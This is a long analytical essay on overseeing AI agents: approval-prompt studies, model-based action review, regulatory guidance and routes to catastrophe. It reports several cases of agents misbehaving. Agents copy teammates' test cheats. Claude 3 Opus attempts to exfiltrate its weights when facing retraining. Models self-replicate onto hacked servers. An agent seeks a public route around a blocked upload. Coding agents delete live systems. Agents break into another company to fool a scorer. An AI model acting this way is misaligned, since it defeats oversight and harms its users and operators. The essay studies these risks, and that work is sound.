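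One alternative is to write rules about consequences, so that "never delete anything" applies whichever tool the agent uses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) introduces software that uses a language model to sort tools by what they can do. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. The software also classifies each tool rather than each call, so a browser would presumably fall into nearly every category.

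Stein suggests that permissions could depend on the context of each call, and that large transfers could require a person to authenticate. The firm can get much of the same protection by limiting the money in the account the agent uses. If the account holds only this week's invoice money, has no overdraft and can't draw on the firm's other accounts, the loss is limited to that sum, whether the agent reaches the account through a payment tool, a browser or a script.

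### What people do with an approval prompt

Most products rely on the owner's approval as their safeguard. An earlier calculation assumed that a person stops 20% of harmful plans. Researchers have since measured rates from about 5% to 76%.

The lowest figures come from Anthropic, which paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent. Partway through, the company replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell as testers got used to approving, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They had less reason to care than a real developer would, because they were not working on their own projects.

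In Yan's independent study of everyday tasks, 113 people without software backgrounds went through a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Fatigue explains little of this, since there were only 18 prompts and the session took about 11 minutes. Some of the approvals were reasonable. Most people (88%) let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

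Another group in the study wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the agent's requests. They felt as much in control as everyone else. Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the owner of the invoice firm would do better with "never pay a new account number" than with "ask me about new account numbers".

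Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
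| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the auditor's file, the last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence added so little that the gain could be chance, and that screen did no better than the log when the problem ran through several intermediate steps. Reviewers also rejected more harmless requests as the screens improved. A firm would need about 11 minutes to approve 20 invoices with the best screen, and about five and a half with the ordinary one.

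These rates are hard to compare because bad requests were much more common in two of the studies. Half of what Hossain's volunteers saw was unsafe, and people probably look harder when they keep finding problems. An owner may approve hundreds of correct invoices before a forged one arrives, which is closer to the situation of Anthropic's testers. But the owner may also check more carefully than a tester would, because the money at risk is their own.

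Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that human review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of file problems. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. It showed a command, such as one to run a setup script, but not what the command would do to the files.

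People do reject proposals in other settings. Users turn down 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. They may mostly be objecting to the design rather than spotting dangers, but they are at least reading the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for one decision on a whole plan, or let the user edit an action before approving it. The invoice agent could prepare one payment list a week, with each supplier's previous bill next to the new one. A €1,250 charge from a supplier that usually bills €12.50 would be hard to miss. After approval, the software would have to check that the agent pays exactly what was on the list.

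*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. The owner would then at least know which of the 20 decisions to spend time on.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40%. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

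Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for code, which a developer can test and usually restore. Watching would work badly for the invoice agent, because the owner might step in only after a wrong payment had gone through. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

The same study sampled nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls from limited context and tended to overcount human involvement, so 73% is an upper limit. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where an error may be hardest to spot afterwards.

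Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company profits when its agents run with fewer interruptions, and Yan's results give this conclusion little support. People whose approval was required for every action blocked more of the excess actions than either of the other groups, although they still let 40% through.

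### Letting software do the approving

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which another model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March. In August it became the default for several plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. By late November, Claude Code's documentation listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

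Some actions skip the reviewing model, because reading a file can't change anything and a user can usually reverse an edit inside the project folder. For the rest, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and the reviewer then examines any action it flags more carefully. If the second check also blocks the action, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

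In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

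The reviewer did worse in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, missing 17% of them, or about nine. In these cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the reviewer could treat "pay the March invoices" as approval to pay a forged invoice dated March.

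Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past it. He now wants to find productive ways to run agents that have no access to anything harmful.

In Yan's study, a third group had a model review each action and pass the doubtful ones to the user. The model passed on all seven excess actions, but users approved 46% of them. Automatic review can save people many routine decisions, but they still have to read any difficult ones it hands back.

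The two methods can work together. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule still makes the system prompt the user in auto mode. Anthropic also lets an organisation require approval for a particular connected tool, even in the mode that skips nearly every other check. The invoice firm could let software approve the reading and matching of bills but require a person to approve any use of the payment tool.

Refusing an action also has to rule out other ways of doing the same thing. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. Similarly, an agent that pays invoices might try the company card if a transfer fails.

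### Five a day

The number of harmful actions that get past the safeguards each day is

N × h × (1 − c)

where N is the number of actions, h the share that would be harmful and c the share of those that the safeguards catch. As an illustration, suppose that agents take 10 million actions a day, that 1 in 100,000 would be harmful, and that the safeguards catch 95% of those. There would be 100 harmful actions a day, and five would get through.

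The assumed 95% is better than the rates from Anthropic's tests. Those tests used particular kinds of danger, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale:

| Who or what checks | Share caught | Harmful actions left per day |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed safeguards | 95% | 5 |
| Auto mode, on the testers' commands | 89% | 11 |
| Auto mode, on 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 17 |
| The human testers | 13.6% | 86 |

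If the five failures in each day's 10 million actions are refundable purchases of €80 each, they cost €400 a day before refunds, which is too little to justify an elaborate control system. If each failure deletes a firm's accounting records, five firms a day lose them, or 1,825 a year. A firm with a separate backup loses a morning's work, but one without may be unable to show which customers still owe it money. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so an average rate isn't enough to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

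If 0.8% of harmful actions were irreversible, which is Anthropic's figure for actions in general, one irreversible harm would get through about every 25 days. The true share is probably higher, because deletions and payments are both more harmful and harder to reverse than most of what agents do.

By the same figures, human review is much more practical for irreversible actions than for all actions. At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing all 10 million daily actions would take about 92,000 hours, or about 11,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 0.8% that are irreversible would take about 92 people. But each would still face about 870 prompts per shift, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

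### What governments ask for

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published detailed guidance for organisations that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It asks organisations to judge the risk by what an agent can do, whether its actions can be undone and how independently it works, and to limit the agent's tools and access before it starts.

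IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, which fit the invoice firm well:

1. The agent proposes each payment and the owner approves every action.
2. They work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making any payment.
3. The agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.
4. The agent pays by itself, and the owner may audit the payments afterwards.

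Organisations also have to check the people who approve the agent's actions. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. An owner who approves a €4,000 payment in one second probably hasn't read it, but one who never overrules the agent may simply have a good agent. Planting a false invoice, much as Anthropic planted a command, would show whether the owner is checking.

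Other governments are helping to classify and monitor the tools. Stein sorts tools into perception, reasoning and action, following a taxonomy from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Stein's monitoring is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which want early warning of agents that can make payments. The monitoring could show regulators where such tools are spreading, but it wouldn't stop a particular payment.

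IMDA advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them. Zhu and Cai are stricter and propose giving an agent more scope only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them. They warn that a button for taking over from the agent doesn't prove that anyone has effective control. The invoice firm could start with a read-only agent, then let it pay bills under €200 to known suppliers. The owner should raise that limit only after catching a planted fake invoice and recovering a test payment.

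## Could this lead to catastrophe, or only to many smaller losses?

A firm that raises its agent's spending limit in small steps can keep its own losses small. It can't control how many other firms run agents on the same model, or what criminals do with theirs. So far, most of the harm from agents (deleted databases, stolen records, misdirected payments) has fallen on one victim or a few dozen at a time. In a catastrophe, losses would arrive faster than people could repair them, or nobody could repair them at all. At least three routes could lead there:

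- Many agents built on one model fail at the same time.
- Attackers use agents against power, water, hospitals or payment systems on a scale that no human group could staff.
- A model pursues a goal nobody gave it, and gets the access and money to keep itself running.

### Many agents failing together

Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in a popular model reaches every agent built on it. If those agents can act inside banks or power networks, one bad update could cause failures in many places at once. Agents could also flood emergency phone lines designed for human callers, or cause what Stein calls "agent bank runs" by all withdrawing money at the same time.

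Agents could cause a bank run even if each one did its job well. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion in deposits and can pay out $1.5 billion in a day. If 200,000 agents react to the same news within an hour by each moving its owner's $10,000 to a better savings account, they will try to withdraw $2 billion, which is more than the bank can pay out that day.

An average failure rate gives no warning of this. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing seriously on any given day, which makes ten failures a day on average. If the failures are independent, nearly every day brings between 1 and 20. If all the agents share one fault, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and then all 10,000 fail together. Between these extremes, the variance of the daily count is

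Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of agents, p the chance that each fails, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 failures a day to about 32.

This route can end in catastrophe only if the agents share a model or a weakness, control something essential, meet the same trigger, and are not stopped in time. Many agents already share a model, but far fewer control anything essential, and several large American banks refuse to let outside agents move money. Stein writes that such structural risks are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised.

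The tools may share weaknesses too. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the new MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Claude Code had helped with most of the AI-assisted servers in the catalogue. If one coding model tends to make a particular mistake, it could repeat it in thousands of otherwise unrelated tools.

### What agents pick up from one another

Agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's output, which can make their failures more correlated. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as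 cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents running the main model, a version of GPT-5.6, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Once they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. Cheating was less common when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after one cheater was planted.

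The effect also had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, although a warning did much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

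Copying a trick that passes a test is much less serious than emptying a bank. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also adopted one another's goals through a message board, so this kind of influence also happens outside experiments. The result for Opus 5.5 suggests that it can also help when agents share a model, because if the model reliably refuses to cheat, every copy will refuse.

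A group can do worse than a single agent even if no member cheats. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging at most 73 at $500 each, an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety target and meeting the cost target.

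Teams of nine agents gave up more safety than one agent working alone. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

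Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program or fix a danger they had noticed. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for safety and giving every agent a written safety specification usually brought the team back to the single agent's level.

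### Attacks that nobody could staff

Attackers who want to disable essential services in many places at once need skilled people for each target. If a country has 5,000 water utilities and breaking into each one takes five specialists two weeks, attacking all of them would take 50,000 person-weeks, or about 1,000 specialists working for a year. Hardly any organisation other than a large state could hire that many, but an attacker with enough computing power could run thousands of agents in parallel.

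The criminal campaigns of 2026 show that agents can already replace a skilled team. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, says that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams at a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. But most of the criminal campaigns went after data or money, which is easier than stopping a physical service. An attacker inside a utility's office network still has to reach the pumps, which may be on a separate network, and the staff may be able to run the pumps by hand.

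This route also requires a model that keeps following the attackers' instructions for long enough, targets that agents can reach over the internet, and defenders who are slower than the attackers. Defenders can repair a flaw before criminals use it, as Google may have done in May, but a small utility may take months to install the repair. On this route, many low-effort attacks on weak targets could more plausibly cause a disaster than one brilliant attack on a strong target.

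### A model that keeps itself running

On the third route, the harmful goal comes from the model itself. The model would also need computers to run on, a way to copy itself or keep its access, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down.

In a 2023 test, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources, copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists tasks such as deceiving a particular person by email, installing a language model on a new server, and hiding traces of activity. GPT-4 needed help even with easier tasks. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explains that people could help the agent when it got stuck for trivial reasons, which makes its exchange with the TaskRabbit worker less impressive than it sounded. However, ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not test the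 version OpenAI released.

Later in 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues named this group of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". They warned that once a system has these abilities, limiting what else it can do may become much harder.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that models' success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-copying rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They then tested whether an agent could complete the whole sequence of breaking into another computer, installing a model and its supporting software there, and getting the copy to answer requests.

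| Model | Working copies, excluding runs where it refused | Working copies in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
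| Qwen3.6-27B (anyone can download it) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on their makers' servers. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from its starting machine to three others in different countries in under three hours, after a single prompt.

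Whether such copies would spread depends on how quickly people remove them. Suppose each copy attempts one break-in an hour, a share s of the attempts succeeds, and defenders remove a share d of all copies each hour. The number of copies then changes each hour by a factor of

(1 + s)(1 − d)

The number of copies shrinks if d, the share that defenders remove each hour, is greater than s / (1 + s), where s is the success rate. At a success rate of 33%, defenders would have to remove about a quarter of the copies every hour. Two Qwen models managed roughly 6% when the copying agent also had to launch the next attack. At that rate, removing just under 6% an hour would be enough. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, which would be much too slow in either case.

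That calculation assumes an unlimited supply of easy targets. Each test server had one simple flaw, no defences and a password the agent could find, and the prompt gave the agent the server's address. A copy also needs a machine with a powerful graphics processor, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines of this kind would probably be the main obstacle.

A copy with money could rent a machine instead of breaking into one. Air and colleagues estimate that a machine for the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or $24 to $48 a day. They did not test whether a model could earn that much.

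Being able to copy itself also doesn't give a model a reason to do so. In these experiments, people told the model to copy itself, and the AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Researchers have provoked such attempts, however. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues describe, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those conditions, the rate was 0.5%.

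Other tests are harder to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an agent must keep an AI service running while another process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. An agent that makes copies in that situation may only be doing the job it was given.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given self-copying by AI models less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. The companies may have good reasons, but models' measured ability to copy themselves was rising when they made these changes.

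### Intelligence without agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks developers should avoid building highly capable agents until they know how to control them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a system must have three properties to be dangerous in the way the third route describes: intelligence, a range of available actions (affordances), and a preference for some outcomes over others. Tools increase only the range of actions.

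Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so an agent could seek survival and power even if its original goal was harmless. Training could make this more likely, because developers can reward only what they can measure. Bengio and colleagues give the apocryphal example of a nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was a number of nails, and huge, useless ones when its quota was a weight. A more capable system is better at finding such gaps between what developers measure and what they intend, which makes the problem worse.

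The argument for catastrophe is weakest where it moves from exploiting a gap to having a lasting goal. OpenAI's agents broke into another company mostly to fool the scorer of a test. Nobody had asked them to go that far, but their goal still came from the test, and nothing suggests that they were trying to survive beyond it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the possible outcome is severe enough to justify caution even if nobody can say how likely it is.

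They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part, the world model, would generate many possible theories about the observed facts, and give more weight to theories that fit the facts and are simple. The other part would answer questions by averaging over the theories. For a proposed action, the estimated probability of harm would be

P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, T) × P(T | data)

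with the sum taken over every theory T. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder. The evidence gives 90% weight to the theory that the folder holds old test files and 10% to the theory that it holds the only backup. Deleting it causes lasting harm only in the second case, so the estimate is 10%. If the owner accepts a risk of at most 1%, the system blocks the deletion. A system that just picked the likeliest theory would have allowed it.

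The system could check the actions of agents that other people build and help scientists design experiments. To keep it from steering events through its own predictions, its operators could ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win can change how people vote, but it cannot change votes in a world without the forecaster, so the system would have no such effect to exploit.

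In 2025 this was mostly a plan. Researchers had tried the central mathematical methods only on narrow subjects with short theories, and the paper left open whether they would work at the scale of leading models. For the near term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing model into a checker. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the approach. Anthropic's auto mode already has one model check another's actions, but the reviewer is an ordinary language model, trained in the way that Bengio and colleagues distrust.

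One objection is that anyone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent with the same loop that turns a text generator into one. A program could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer with a tool, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that another copy of the system should screen dangerous questions and answers. They say that security measures and laws would also be necessary.

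This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to misuse, because the person who builds the loop supplies the goal. The Scientist AI might still reduce the danger of a model that develops its own goal, but it would do little to stop a person from choosing a terrible one. Companies also have a commercial reason to build the loop, since a company that sells answers could earn more by carrying them out. If most agents relied on the same checker, they would also share its mistakes, which could make the first route possible again.

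### How close the tests come to the real thing

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make an AI system hard to control, such as deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each test measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole ability, and carried over to real use. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They called the evidence on self-copying "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results.

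None of the 19 studies closely resembled real use. Uuk and colleagues think this may never change for the most dangerous abilities, since no responsible researcher would release a model to see whether it escapes. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, before most of the progress that Air and colleagues measured.

The gap differs between the three routes:

| Route | Nearest evidence | What it leaves out |
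|---|---|---|
| Agents failing together | Cheating in simulated networks of 256 agents | Control of anything essential, and people who could intervene |
| Attacks on essential systems | Real thefts from dozens of organisations in one campaign | Physical equipment and its operators |
| A model that sustains itself | Copies installed on weak test servers, on instruction | A lasting goal, an income and determined defenders |

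The evidence for attacks on essential systems is the closest to reality, because real criminals have already done much of what that route requires.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant ones, according to the blog Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a more immediate concern with agents, which is that people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm. The safety report also found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, so a good test result may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

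Bengio chairs the report, but its advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and its conclusions are milder than those of his own paper. The report came out before Air and colleagues' results and the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the losses might stay small

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to manage AI much as it has managed earlier technologies, and they could cite many corrective steps in support. Railway now delays deletions, several banks have blocked outside agents, and Anthropic has closed attackers' accounts. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack. Small failures can help prevent large ones if the small ones come first and people notice them.

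*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists, warns that people check agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up, sometimes without noticing. Bollinger and colleagues consider this drift within institutions a nearer danger than an agent that escapes, because it doesn't require agents to have new abilities. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine repair job in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system. This caused a costly 13-hour outage, but somebody noticed and the service was restored.

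In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real case of AI operating outside human control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Both sides can cite that incident, because OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, but investigators could still work out what had happened.

People can also withdraw an agent's access. Bollinger and colleagues observe that the strongest models run through a small number of cloud providers, so those companies can detect a runaway agent and, presumably, cut it off. This works much less well against a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machines. Downloadable models are weaker than the best ones for now, though Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in the copying test when neither refused.

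Withdrawing access also becomes harder as people depend more on agents. If thousands of hospitals and payment companies relied on one model, its maker could stop a dangerous fault by switching the model off, but they would all lose it at once. A hospital could accept that if it can run for a week without its agents, but not if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.
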